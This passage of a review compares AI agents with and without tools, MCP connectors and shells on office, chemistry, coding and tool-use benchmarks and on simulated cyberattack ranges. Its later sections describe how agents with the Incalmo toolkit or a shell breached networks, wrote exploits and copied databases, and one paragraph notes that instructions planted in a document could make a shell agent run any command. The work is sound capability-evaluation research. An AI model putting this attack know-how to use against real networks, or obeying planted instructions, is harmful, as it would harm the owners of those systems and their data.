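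Tool use cannot explain some of these changes. Neither version called a tool in the media player VLC, but when tools became available, the reasoning version's score there rose from 24.7% to 40.0% and the other version's fell from 27.1% to 16.5%. Fan and colleagues attribute such swings to the altered prompt and to variation between runs. The VLC set has only 17 tasks, but swings this large are still a reason to distrust small differences in this line of work.

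The reasoning version used a tool on fewer than a quarter of the tasks where one could have helped. Rewarding it for tool calls raised its use of spreadsheet tools from 3% to 33% of tasks, but did not improve its performance on tasks outside its training. The calls ran without errors but often did nothing useful. For example, the model tried a find-and-replace with a search pattern 23 times and never got the result it needed, and the server reported success even when the pattern had matched no text. The studies of shell agents found that an agent can recover from an error it sees, but here the server's response did not show the model that anything had gone wrong.

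### With and without a shell

In *MCPWorld*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 201 tasks in ten open-source applications, including VS Code and the 3D graphics program Blender. They gave the model mouse and keyboard control, MCP tools, or both. All three conditions also included a shell, even the one labelled "GUI-Only", so they repeated the experiment without the shell. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

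| What the agent could use | With a shell | Without a shell |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse and keyboard | 70.65 | 67.00 |
| MCP tools | 53.23 | 43.00 |
| Both | 75.12 | 65.50 |

Adding MCP tools to mouse and keyboard raised the score by 4.5 points when the agent had a shell and lowered it by 1.5 points when it did not. The difference was much larger on the 45 hardest tasks, where MCP tools raised the score from 35.56% to 51.11% (seven more tasks) with a shell and lowered it from 33.33% to 28.89% (two fewer) without one. These task counts are too small for the exact sizes to mean much, but the general-purpose shell and the narrower MCP tools seem to have worked better together than either did alone.

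One likely reason is that the servers lacked functions the agent needed. Yan and colleagues mostly used servers that volunteers and other outside developers had already written, whereas the set in OSWorld-MCP was partly custom-made. When the agent had no mouse and keyboard, missing functions accounted for 48% of its failures. A shell can replace some of those functions if the model can program.

This result is somewhat at odds with the Microsoft study described earlier, in which a catalogue added less than one point for agents that had a shell. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is an older model, and many tasks in Blender or a drawing program are hard to do from a command line. Both differences would make ready-made tools more useful.

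### Search tools on exam questions

*Help or Hurdle?* (Song, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) found that MCP tools lowered accuracy by an average of 9.5% across six models, including GPT-4, Claude 4 and DeepSeek-V3. Accuracy fell by 1.4% on general knowledge questions, 10.2% on reasoning and 17.0% on code generation. These are relative changes, and the scores in the paper's results table give a fall of about 14% for code generation. Qwen-2.5 accounts for almost half of the fall on code. GPT-4 improved on both reasoning and code, and its score on one set of mathematics problems rose from 39% to 65%.

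The contrast with OSWorld-MCP comes mostly from what the tools were for. Song and colleagues used 25 existing datasets of problems that a model can answer from what it already knows, such as law-school entrance questions and short Python exercises. Their 30 sets of tools mostly searched the web, Wikipedia or a programmers' forum. Search results rarely help with a logic puzzle, but the model still has to read them. The models' input text grew by a factor of between 3 and 237. In OSWorld-MCP, by contrast, tool calls directly changed the spreadsheet or document that the agent had been asked to edit.

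Song and colleagues also told the models to use the tools and analysed only the runs in which they did. They therefore measured the effect of using a search tool on questions that seldom need one, whereas OSWorld-MCP measured the effect of having tools available. Analysing only those runs could also bias the comparison. If models used tools on the harder questions, and the scores without tools included the easier ones, some of the fall in scores would appear even if the tools did no harm.

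The connected agents got forum posts rather than a way to run and correct their programs, so evaluators of dangerous capabilities can't infer from the code result that connected agents program worse in general.

### Chemistry

Chemists were comparing models with and without tools before MCP existed. ChemCrow, a system from 2023, connected GPT-4 to 18 tools for organic synthesis, drug discovery and materials design. Its developers tested it on only 14 tasks, mostly about making compounds. In *ChemToolAgent*, Yu, Baker and colleagues (2024) considered those tasks too narrow to show where tools help, so they built a successor with 29 tools and tested it on 1,086 problems. The table gives its scores as percentages.

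| Problem | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with tools | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convert one chemical notation to another | 0 | 70 | 2 | 70 |
| Predict the product of a reaction | 12 | 78 | 22 | 80 |
| Propose ingredients for a given product | 0 | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| School and college exam questions | 80.5 | 71.0 | 76.7 | 70.0 |
| College calculations | 60.7 | 60.1 | 60.7 | 65.9 |
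| Graduate exam questions | 40.5 | 33.8 | 52.3 | 45.9 |

On the first three kinds of problem, the two models score nearly the same with tools, however well they did without them, because the tools produce the answers. Yu and colleagues reviewed GPT-4o's failures on the specialised problems with a chemist and traced more than 99% of them to wrong answers from the tools, many of which are small neural networks. The model only had to pick the right tool and pass on its answer, so the quality of the tools limited its score.

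On exam questions, by contrast, more than 90% of the failures were reasoning errors, usually a slip in the middle of an otherwise sound solution. Yu and colleagues suspect that choosing tools and interpreting their output distracts the model from the problem. That is a guess, but it would also fit the losses Song and colleagues found.

A model that ignored its tools would have kept its original score on the exams, so these losses reflect how the agent handled its tools more than what the tools could offer. To estimate the most a model could do, evaluators can run it with and without the tools and take the better result on each kind of task.

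### Whether the gains persist in newer models

Most of the models above are now a year or more old. Newer experiments with scientific software still show gains from added tools, and for strong models these gains can be larger than any in OSWorld-MCP.

*PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (Zhang, Qomi and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 200 multiple-choice questions whose answers come from PHREEQC, a program that simulates the chemistry of water and minerals. The agent could write an input file, run the simulator and read the output. Compared with the better of two prompts without tools, this raised scores from 42.0% to 83.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, from 35.0% to 72.5% for GPT-5.4 and from 39.0% to 54.0% for the older GPT-5.1. Asking the models to reason at length instead changed their scores by at most eight points in either direction, since they can't carry out the numerical simulation by reasoning alone.

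The weakest model in the test, Gemini 3 Flash, fell from 40.5% to 23.5% with the simulator. The simulator returned only an outline of its output, so the model had to look up each section separately and repeatedly ran out of steps before answering. When the output appeared directly in the conversation, the same model scored 47.0%, above its original 40.5%.

Zhang and colleagues also stress that models with tools get some questions wrong that they had answered correctly without them. With the simulator, Opus 4.6 missed 14 of the 84 questions it had answered correctly unaided. This is less worrying than it sounds, because that 17% error rate is about the same as its error rate with the simulator on all 200 questions. Many of the earlier correct answers were probably lucky guesses, since each question had four options and models' unaided scores were between 27% and 42%.

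*Crucible* (Liu, Li et al., 2026), the largest of the new chemistry tests, gave 14 models with downloadable weights 1,078 research tasks and 75 specialised tools, all through MCP. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models scored between 0.13 and 0.24 without tools and between 0.30 and 0.55 with them. Every model gained, and the better ones generally gained more. GLM-5.3, which came first, rose from 0.239 to 0.545, while Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, which came last, rose from 0.148 to 0.302.

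In OSWorld-MCP, the models that did worst without tools gained the most from them, and in ChemToolAgent, tools nearly closed the gap between two models. The tasks explain at least part of the difference from Crucible, because a good model can make more of the same tools when a task requires more judgement. Converting a chemical notation takes only one tool call. In Crucible, the agent has to choose a method, set it up and judge whether the result makes chemical sense, and a tool does only some of that. For instance, GLM-5.3 predicted an 80% yield for a reaction that actually yielded 0.5%, after dismissing the possibility that an additive would spoil the catalyst.

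Crucible overstates what the chemistry tools alone contribute. The runs without tools also lacked Python and file access, so the gain includes whatever the models could have programmed for themselves. In one group of tasks, the agent has to find good reaction conditions by trying them, and it scores zero for any it hasn't tried, so no model could do these tasks without tools.

*ReTRACE* (2026) avoids this problem by removing one group of tools at a time from Claude Opus 4.8, which had to plan how to make a given molecule from simpler ones. Without a specialised program trained to take molecules apart, the model's first plan was acceptable for 42.3% of molecules, down from 70.3%. At least one of its ten best plans was acceptable for 77.8% of molecules, down about ten points. Removing the tools for inspecting a molecule's structure and properties made no significant difference. Each version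 ran only once, but the pattern is plausible because a strong model can handle the routine operations itself while still benefiting from a predictor that supplies knowledge it lacks.

In *Science Done on a Machine by a Machine* (2026), working chemists similarly report that a general coding agent can now do the same job as the specialised agents that computational chemists used to build. These experts are turning their specialised agents into skills and MCP tools that any general coding agent can call. This is testimony, not a measurement. If they are right, a general agent no longer needs a specialised system like ChemCrow built around it, but it still benefits from the expertise that went into such systems.

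## Whether models that code well are also the ones that use tools well

If a coding score predicted how well a model uses tools, evaluators could run only the coding test. The two skills are statistically independent if a model's coding score gives no information about its tool use. They are independent in a more practical sense if a model that programs badly can still use a connector well. The scores of recent models suggest that the two skills are independent in the practical sense but not in the statistical one.

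### What tool-use benchmarks score

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,000 tasks for 36 real MCP servers with 220 tools. In one task, a user wants the abstract of a 2024 paper on advertising controls and the date and locality of the company's own most engaging campaign between 2015 and 2023. The prompt doesn't name any tools. On average, the agent has 15 tools to choose from and needs about four of them, and nearly every task requires at least two servers. The agent has to pick the right tools from several similar ones, fill in their arguments, use one result to decide on the next call, and handle real errors such as rate limits.

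A judge model then compares the agent's final answer with a list of facts and scores each fact 0, 0.5 or 1. The agent passes if the average is at least 0.75. Scale Labs, which runs the public leaderboard, reports that on the advertising task GLM 4.5 found the paper but not the campaign records, and failed with 0.4. GPT-5 found both and identified that three campaigns had tied for first place. Because the judge model scores only the final answer, MCP-Atlas mostly measures how well agents find and combine information, and gives no separate credit for changing a record correctly.

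Bandi and colleagues also used an automated diagnosis to sort about 6,900 failures by 20 models. Choosing the wrong tool accounted for 9.0% and badly formed arguments for 6.9%. In another 10.3% the agent failed to recover from an error, and in 10.5% it called no tool at all. In the remaining 63.3%, the agent misunderstood the task, stopped before it had everything it needed, or drew the wrong conclusion from what it had found. These failures had little to do with the mechanics of tool calls, so the score depends heavily on comprehension, planning and persistence, which programming also requires.

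Finding a tool is harder when the catalogue is long. *LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen et al., 2025) gave agents 95 everyday tasks and a search function over 527 tools on 70 servers. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 79% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4 71% and GPT-5 53%, while most of the 12 models completed between 30% and 50%. Nearly half of all errors came from failures to retrieve the right tool, partly because the search software returned only the five closest matches to the agent's query.

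Mo and colleagues started from 5,588 server listings and removed every server that needed an API key. This makes the benchmark easy for others to run, but it excludes the connectors that let an agent act with a user's authority. The remaining servers mostly provide stored skill and public information.

Two other benchmarks, MCP-Universe and Toolathlon, check the outcome with custom scripts. This is more objective than having a model judge it, but the scripts take so much work to write that the benchmarks have only 231 and 108 tasks. τ-Bench, from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, tests whether a model can help a customer complete a task from beginning to end. Its latest version, τ³-Bench, adds voice conversations and large collections of internal company documents. The banking part is still difficult, and the best score for it reported by Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking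 company, is 51.3%, by Qwen3.8 Max.

### The same models on coding and tool use

Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* results, last updated in October 2026, cover 89 tasks that an agent completes through a shell, such as training a small, accurate text classifier. Vals AI ran most models in the same scaffold, and Scale Labs uses one set-up for MCP-Atlas. The two lists share 24 models, and the table shows half of them, with each model's rank among the 24.

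| Model | MCP-Atlas, % | Rank | Terminal-Bench 2.1, % | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 88.1 | 1 | 69.3 | 11 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2 | 2 | 85.0 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.8 | 3 | 84.6 | 3 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 84.5 | 4 | 67.4 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 83.6 | 6 | 74.2 | 7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.8 | 10 | 85.8 | 1 |
| Inkling Small | 79.2 | 11 | 55.1 | 17 |
| GLM 5.1 | 75.6 | 16 | 56.9 | 16 |
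| GPT-5.5 | 75.3 | 17 | 76.4 | 6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64.4 | 19 | 42.0 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 57.1 | 22 | 34.1 | 24 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.2 | 24 | 43.8 | 22 |

Across all 24 models, the Spearman rank correlation between the two tests is 0.75, where 1 would mean the same order on both and 0 would mean no relation. With so few models, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9, and the two lists do not always use the same reasoning settings. Even so, the skills are clearly not statistically independent.

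The correlation is much weaker among the best tool users. It is 0.19 for the top 12 models on MCP-Atlas, compared with 0.61 for the bottom 12. This is partly because the top 12 scores are within nine points of each other and each has a margin of error of at least two points, so their order is partly chance. A high coding score is good evidence that a model is not a poor tool user, but it doesn't help much in identifying which of the leading models is best with tools.

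The exceptions are all pairs of models from different developers. Six developers have more than one model on both lists, which gives 35 pairs of models from the same developer, and in all 35 the model that codes better also uses tools better. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol do better at coding than their tool scores would suggest, while Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max do better with tools than their coding scores would suggest.

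The choice of scaffold explains some of this. GPT-5.5 scored 76.4% in the scaffold that Vals AI used for most models, but only 57.3% in Codex, OpenAI's own coding scaffold. With the Codex score, GPT-5.5 would no longer be an exception, and the overall correlation would rise to 0.81.

The choice of coding test also matters, because one model's scores on two coding tests can differ as much as its scores on coding and tool use. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* consists of long software-engineering tasks and is designed to avoid code that models saw in training. Muse Spark 1.1 ranks first on the part that uses private company code, with 51.5%, according to Morph, a software vendor that compiled Scale's results, so it codes well by that measure. Gemini 4 Argon, which is missing from MCP-Atlas, solved 57.7% of Terminal-Bench 2.1 but 99.2% of the newer SWE-Bench Pro V2, where Scale Labs lists three models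 above 99%.

Qwen and Muse Spark probably do lean towards tool use, though, because they also do well on a second tool benchmark. Qwen3.8 Max leads on τ³-Bench's banking tasks, and Muse Spark 1.3 is third with 50.5%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a harder successor to the test in the table, Muse Spark 1.3 is 20th of the 23 models in Snorkel AI's list, which appears to run from best to worst. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* shows Kimi K3.1 Pro (67.2%), Gemini 4 Carbon (65.2%) and GPT-6.2 Astra (64.1%) leading among the newest models. None of these three is in the top three on the banking tasks, and none has an MCP-Atlas score yet.

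### Why the correlation does not settle the question

One explanation for the correlation is that some models are better at most things. A model that reads instructions carefully, keeps track of a plan and notices its own mistakes will do well on both tests, even if it never uses its programming skill to call a tool. Another explanation is that a developer that trains a new model on long coding tasks probably trains it on tool calls at the same time, so both scores rise together. The perfect agreement within each developer's models fits either explanation.

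Factor analysis, a method that looks for a few hidden traits behind many test scores, could help separate general ability from anything specific to code. But the same models must take many tests, because a single general trait can always account for the correlation between two tests. An experiment would be more informative, such as training a model only on tool calls and checking whether its coding improves.

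The tests also overlap. Between a fifth and a quarter of MCP-Atlas tasks belong to a coding category, whose servers manage code repositories or run programs, so some correlation with coding ability is built into the benchmark.

More importantly for an evaluator, a correlation describes the order of the models but does not measure the level any of them reaches. Suppose a developer decided that a model scoring below 50% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 was too weak a programmer to need further tests as an agent. Four of the 24 models would fall below that line. On MCP-Atlas, Inkling scores 76%, Kimi K2.5 64%, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite 57% and Claude Haiku 4.5 40%. The percentages on the two tests are not on a common scale, but three of these four models complete most of the MCP-Atlas tasks, which typically involve several servers and about ten calls.

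A model needs even less skill to use a simple connector. Ding, Zhu and Liu (2025), in *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents*, tested models available in May 2025, including cheap ones such as GPT-4o-mini. Most did well on single-tool requests, such as finding the nearest pizza shop through a Google Maps server. Results varied far more when the models had to control a browser and deal with unpredictable web pages. Programming skill may matter little for the pizza task, since the model only has to supply a place and a search term.

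A model that codes well can also score badly with tools. Bandi and colleagues describe o3 Pro as a leading model on mathematical and coding benchmarks, yet it passed only 44.5% of MCP-Atlas tasks. In 40% of its failures, it never called a tool. This looks more like a tendency to answer from memory than an inability to use tools, and the testers had added no system prompt to discourage it. An evaluator would have to instruct or train o3 Pro to use connectors before trusting its score as a measure of what it can do with them.

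### Calling tools through code

Coding skill becomes useful again when an agent has many calls to make. Suppose a company wants to know which customers have invoices more than 30 days overdue, and its agent has connectors to a customer database and a billing service. With ordinary tool calls, the agent asks for the list of customers and then makes one call for each, reading every reply. For 200 customers that is 201 calls. If the scaffold offers the same connectors as functions, the agent can write a short program instead:

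```python
late = []
for c in customers.list_all():
    for inv in billing.list_invoices(customer=c["id"]):
        if inv["days_overdue"] > 30:
            late.append((c["name"], inv["amount"]))

print(late)
```

A sandbox runs the program, which still makes 201 calls, but the model writes only once and reads only the final list, so the other invoices never enter its context. The connectors still supply the access, but the model now has to write a correct loop and filter. If it confuses the due date with the date of issue, the program will run without an error and give the wrong answer.

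The idea of having models call tools by writing code is older than MCP's popularity. In the CodeAct experiments of 2024, models wrote Python as their actions instead of making one structured call at a time, which often let them complete more tasks that needed several tools. In 2025 Cloudflare, which runs a large network for websites, applied the same approach to MCP servers under the name Code Mode. Anthropic's engineers also described large savings in tokens (the words and word fragments that models read and write) when a model calls MCP tools through code. But *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* points out that Anthropic's account is an engineering report, not a controlled comparison.

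### How many tokens a shorter tool list saves

Calling tools through code saves tokens partly because the model's context no longer has to include every tool's description. A scaffold can get the same saving without code by sending a description only when the model requests it.

GitHub's official MCP server has 44 tools. Suppose each description takes 150 tokens. A model retains nothing between requests, so a scaffold that sends the full list each time will send 44 × 150 × 20 = 132,000 tokens of descriptions over a task with 20 exchanges. Sending seven descriptions instead takes 21,000. If the model looks up five more at the start and they stay in context throughout, they add 15,000, and the agent still saves 96,000 tokens.

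*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* measured a difference of about this size. Four scaffolds that sent all 44 descriptions used a median of 216,986 input tokens to complete a task. A fifth, Hermes, sent seven and used 70,836. But Hermes used 83,954 tokens on the same task with no MCP server attached, so it is evidently economical anyway, and some of the saving probably has nothing to do with how it delivers descriptions. The saving in money is also smaller than the saving in tokens, because hosted providers charge roughly a tenth of the usual price for text that a model has recently read.

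### The command line against MCP

A model that can use a shell may not need tool descriptions. It has seen many examples of common command-line programs in training, so it can type `gh pr create` to propose a change on GitHub without first reading how the command works.

*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* tested this with one task, five models and seven scaffolds. The agent had to find an issue in a private GitHub repository, create a branch, apply a supplied patch, commit it, open a pull request and count the files in a folder. The researchers then checked the repository themselves rather than relying on the agent's own report. Five of the scaffolds could use either GitHub's MCP server or the command line. The other two, pi and Tau, had no MCP support.

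Neither MCP nor the command line consistently used fewer tokens. In 13 comparisons with the same scaffold and model, MCP used between 0.43 and 29 times as many tokens as the command line, with a median of 0.93. Identical runs often differed by a factor of 1.5, so most of these ratios could be due to chance. Three of 19 runs failed with each interface. The choice of scaffold had a much larger effect on token use, with a twentyfold difference between the lowest and the highest.

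In repeated runs of two models on local hardware, the weaker model did somewhat better with MCP and the stronger one did somewhat better with the command line. In the five scaffolds that supported both interfaces, the weaker model, with 27 billion parameters, completed 13 of 14 runs with MCP and 11 of 15 with the command line. GLM-5.2, the larger model, completed 12 of 15 with MCP and all 14 with the command line. We would expect this pattern if ready-made tools help weaker models more, but there are too few runs to show that they do. All three of GLM-5.2's failures came from a single scaffold. The smaller model had trouble with the command line in only two scaffolds, and it completed 19 of 20 command-line runs in the others.

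Agents did not always use the interface they were given. In a companion experiment with a public repository, the MCP server was available in all 21 runs, but the agent used only the server's tools in six runs and only shell commands in another six. Some agents sent requests straight to GitHub's web API. Telling agents which interface to use made little difference. Removing the credentials for the alternative did work, and every command-line run with a record of its calls then stayed on the command line. An evaluation that connects a tool and assumes the agent used it may therefore credit the tool with something the agent did another way.

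### Are connectors only a convenience for good programmers?

There is a strong case that models that code well also use tools well. The scaffolds pi and Tau cannot connect to an MCP server, yet they completed all eight of their runs in the main experiment. They used about 15,000 tokens, while the scaffolds with MCP support typically used between 75,000 and 290,000. In the Microsoft study described earlier, a catalogue of specialised tools added less than a point for agents that already had a shell. Connectors called through code are in effect a library of functions, which a model that codes well can usually write for itself. On this view, a marketplace saves such a model some work but adds little to what it can do.

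The GitHub task, however, favoured the command line, because GitHub has a mature command-line client and the agents already had a credential for it. Without the credential, `gh` was useless to them however well they could program. A token in a configuration file gives the same access as a credential supplied through MCP, but most people who use an assistant will never create such a file, so their agents usually get access through a connector.

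The convenience argument also depends on the model being good at programming, but many agents will run on cheaper models. The 27-billion-parameter model, which fits on a single workstation, completed the GitHub task through MCP in all five scaffolds that offered MCP. In one of them it used 108 tool calls and 2.4 million tokens, compared with 17,416 tokens using the command line in Tau. That scaffold would be a poor choice for a business paying by the token, but someone running the model privately, with no bill for each token, might not mind the waste.

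Companies may also withhold the shell on purpose. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) argues that MCP suits unsupervised agents better because servers can check the form of each argument and limit how often each user calls a tool. If an agent has a shell, it argues, an attacker who plants instructions in a document could get the agent to run any command. Checking an argument's form can confirm that a payment amount is a number, but not that anyone owes the money. Still, an agent without a shell cannot run a program to get around a missing tool, however well it codes, so its connectors determine what it can do.

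## Experiments with attack toolkits on simulated networks

Researchers can safely extend the comparisons described so far from harmless work to cyberattacks by using a cyber range, a simulated network whose computers have weaknesses for an agent to find. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas et al., 2025), a joint project of Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, compared giving an agent a shell with giving it an attack toolkit on 40 such networks of 22 to 50 computers. The agent had to copy sensitive files out of ten of the networks and take full control of important machines in the other thirty.

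One of the networks imitates that of the credit-reporting company Equifax. In 2017, intruders entered Equifax through web servers with a publicly known flaw, found passwords stored in plain text, and used them to take data from 48 databases. An attack like this has many stages that depend on each other, so an agent has to get into a web server before it can reach the databases behind it.

### Planning in five tasks

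With the Incalmo toolkit, the model selects one of five tasks: scan a network, move to another machine, gain higher privileges on a machine, search it for useful information, or copy data out. Prewritten software then carries out the task, so the model doesn't type attack commands itself. When the task is to move to a particular machine, for example, the software looks up that machine's known weaknesses, finds a matching program in a library, runs it and returns the result.

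Three services support the agent. One records everything it has discovered, one works out possible routes through the network, and one keeps control of the machines it has already taken. The model writes its plans as short Python functions, so it still programs a little, for instance by writing a loop that repeats a task for every database. The toolkit adds stored skill and reliability but no authority, because it supplies no passwords or accounts and the agent has to find them in the network.

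The strongest competing agent was Claude Sonnet 4 with a shell and a prompt that the researchers wrote with a security expert. Its shell ran on Kali Linux, a version of Linux with the standard programs for security testing, so both agents could use attack software written by others.

Sonnet 4 reached at least one critical asset (an important machine or file) in 37 of the 40 networks with the toolkit, and in three with the shell. Successful attacks with the toolkit took between 12 and 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees.

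This measure is generous because it counts a network as a success if the agent reaches one asset in any of five attempts. On stricter measures both agents score lower, but the gap remains. The toolkit agent succeeded in all five attempts in 28 networks, while the shell agent did so in none. Over its five attempts combined, the toolkit agent found every critical asset in nine networks, while the shell agent never found more than 24% of them in any network. The model still had to do the planning, and the toolkit agent often missed assets because the model took one and stopped, or didn't query the route-finding service for others.

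Singer and colleagues went through the shell agent's logs to see why it failed. Depending on the model and the network, between 47% and 90% of its commands were irrelevant to any workable attack. Some, for example, tried to exploit services that had no flaw. Of the relevant tasks, it got between 6% and 41% wrong. Raw output also piled up in the model's context, with one command returning more than 30,000 characters of file names. Agents with a shell usually recovered from a bad command in the office tasks described earlier, but here they often had no correct plan to go back to.

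Results from two other systems suggest that a large stock of tools was not enough, with or without a language model. CAI, an open-source attack system, gives a model a larger library of low-level MCP tools. It reached no critical assets in the ten networks where the researchers tried it. In one run with Sonnet 4, it used nine commands to find the web servers, tried three unrelated exploits and stopped. Caldera, a program from the non-profit MITRE, has more than 1,000 prewritten attack actions but no language model to choose among them. It also reached no critical assets, and it frequently attacked its own machine.

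### Taking the toolkit apart

Singer and colleagues then changed one part of the system at a time. To limit the cost, they ran these tests on ten of the networks, and on only three when they replaced the prewritten programs with a model.

| Set-up | Models | Networks with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Full toolkit | Ten, each tested separately | 6 to 9 of 10, depending on the model |
| Toolkit, but the model can't consult the supporting services | Several | 1 to 5 fewer than with the full toolkit |
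| 19 low-level actions instead of the five tasks | Ten, each tested separately | 0 of 10 for every model |
| Five tasks, but a model carries them all out | Sonnet 3.5 | 0 of 3 |

The toolkit mattered much more than the choice of model. Of the ten models, the small ones, such as Claude Haiku 3.5 and GPT-4o mini, succeeded as a group in nine of the ten networks when they had the toolkit, while large models with a shell succeeded in two. On the Equifax network, Haiku 3.5 with the toolkit copied the data from every database, while Sonnet 4 with a shell copied a single file. Haiku 3.5 did this even though it planned poorly. In one run on another network, it wasted 35 minutes taking over the same 15 web servers twice but still reached the databases.

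The result with 19 low-level actions is the most informative for test designers. These actions included reading a file and running a particular exploit, and they mirrored the library that the toolkit itself draws on. The models could still consult the supporting services, so they had much the same prewritten attack code as before and the same record of the network, but none succeeded anywhere. They lacked the software that decides which actions to run, on which machine and in what order, to complete a task.

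That set-up did even worse than a bare shell, probably because the models could use only the predefined actions and could not write their own commands for anything the list left out. Singer and colleagues report the result briefly and do not analyse the failures, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from this restriction and how much from the longer chains of decisions.

The level at which a tool works therefore seems to matter more than whether the model has tools. Many connectors resemble the 19 low-level actions, because their developers turned each function of an existing API into a separate tool. An evaluator who saw a model fail with such tools could easily conclude that the model was incapable, even though it would have succeeded in most networks with five better-designed tools.

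At ServiceNow, by contrast, a single general tool worked better than a catalogue of narrow ones, because the agents already knew how to do the office work and needed only a way to carry it out. The models in the Incalmo study mostly did not know how to conduct the attack, so a general tool was not enough. A long list of small actions can give an agent less freedom than a shell and less expertise than a finished procedure.

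In the last row of the table, Sonnet 3.5 still planned using the five tasks, but other copies of Sonnet 3.5 carried them out by writing low-level commands. The supporting services stayed in place. The agent succeeded in all three networks when the researchers replaced only the program for moving between machines, but in none when they replaced all five programs.

One would expect this if errors accumulate across steps. Suppose the model carries out each kind of task correctly 60% of the time and the prewritten programs never fail. If the model replaces one program, the agent has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. The chance falls to about 33% if it replaces all five, and lower still if the attack needs the same kind of task several times. But the researchers capped each model-run task at ten interactions to save money, and a higher limit might have let some of these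 attacks succeed.

### What the study leaves out

Singer and colleagues acknowledge that the attacks relied on known flaws and that nobody was defending the networks. An agent could therefore scan noisily without anyone noticing and cutting it off. They also could not test OpenAI's reasoning models or GPT-5, because those models' safeguards blocked them from carrying out attacks.

In a June 2025 summary of an earlier version of the study, Anthropic noted that the researchers had also built part of the toolkit with these scenarios in mind, and that an attacker would have to add tools to threaten real networks. OSWorld-MCP had a similar weakness, since some of its tools began as solutions to its own tasks. Software generated the layouts of 30 of the 40 networks, so the attack toolkit was probably not fitted to particular layouts, but its library may suit these networks' flaws unusually well.

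The time limit may also have favoured the toolkit. Each attempt ended after 75 minutes, which is plenty for an agent that can start a whole procedure with one request but short for one that has to work out every command. In later tests, agents with only general tools kept making progress over many hours.

### The same networks with standard tools

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) reports results on nine of the Incalmo ranges without the toolkit. The models had a code editor and a terminal on Kali Linux, with programs such as Metasploit, a widely used collection of ready-made exploits. At least one Claude model reached a critical asset in five attempts on four of the ranges, but none did on the other five. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on a type of network where earlier Claude models had always failed without the toolkit. With the toolkit, all ten models in the Incalmo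 study, including the small ones, had succeeded on a network of that type.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a closer look at the Equifax range. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities*, quotes its announcement that Sonnet 4.5 could succeed on "a minority of the networks" with only standard, open-source tools. (Attackers used a similar combination of a Claude model and ordinary security programs in the GTG-1002 campaign of 2025.) Anthropic compared three agents on this range:

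- Sonnet 3.5 with a shell searched its own machine for files, decided that the environment was too restricted and gave up without ever scanning the target network.
- Sonnet 3.5 with the toolkit took the data from all 48 databases.
- Sonnet 4.5 with a shell recognised the web software, remembered its known flaw, wrote a working exploit and went through the web server to the databases. It succeeded in two of five attempts.

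Sonnet 3.5, an older model, gave up at the start when it had a shell but succeeded completely when a toolkit handled the technical details. Anthropic infers that the model could already plan an attack but lacked the technical knowledge to carry one out. That fits the toolkit run but doesn't fully explain the shell run, in which the model never looked for its target. That seems more like a failure of planning. Perhaps the model also learned what an attack consists of from the toolkit's list of five sensible tasks.

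Sonnet 4.5 recalled from memory some of what the toolkit would otherwise have supplied. The Equifax breach is one of the best-documented in history, and working exploits for the flaw have been public since 2017, so the model may have seen many examples in training. Singer and colleagues had warned that their networks could become easier once their published code entered training data. Recall matters less to an evaluator here than it would on an exam, because attackers who rely on known flaws need it. But it makes success on this range weak evidence that the model could exploit less famous flaws.

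Without the toolkit, Sonnet 4.5 made meaningful progress on four of the nine ranges but still none on the other five. In the original study, Sonnet 4 with a shell had succeeded in two of ten networks, while the ten models with the toolkit had each succeeded in six to nine. The toolkit's advantage had therefore shrunk but was still large. This comparison is rough, since the two sets of networks may not be identical and Anthropic did not publish a run of Sonnet 4.5 with the toolkit.

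Leaving out the toolkit also affects what Anthropic concluded from the tests. In the system card, Anthropic treats the five failures as evidence of a "critical gap" in the model's ability to carry out attacks mostly by itself, and therefore of lower risk. It says it left out the toolkit because the models had improved. But the toolkit was public, and weaker models had done better with it than Sonnet 4.5 did without it. The shell-only test is a good measure of the model's own progress, but it underestimates what an attacker could do with the model by roughly the amount the toolkit would have added.

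### The UK AI Security Institute's ranges

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models, has published a longer series of results. Its range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens in a run, compared with fewer than six million in the most expensive Incalmo run. AISI's posts on the range don't describe a specialised attack toolkit, but they don't list the agent's tools either.

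In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the whole attack. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. The newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. By the summer, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 completed nearly all of The Last Ones on average.

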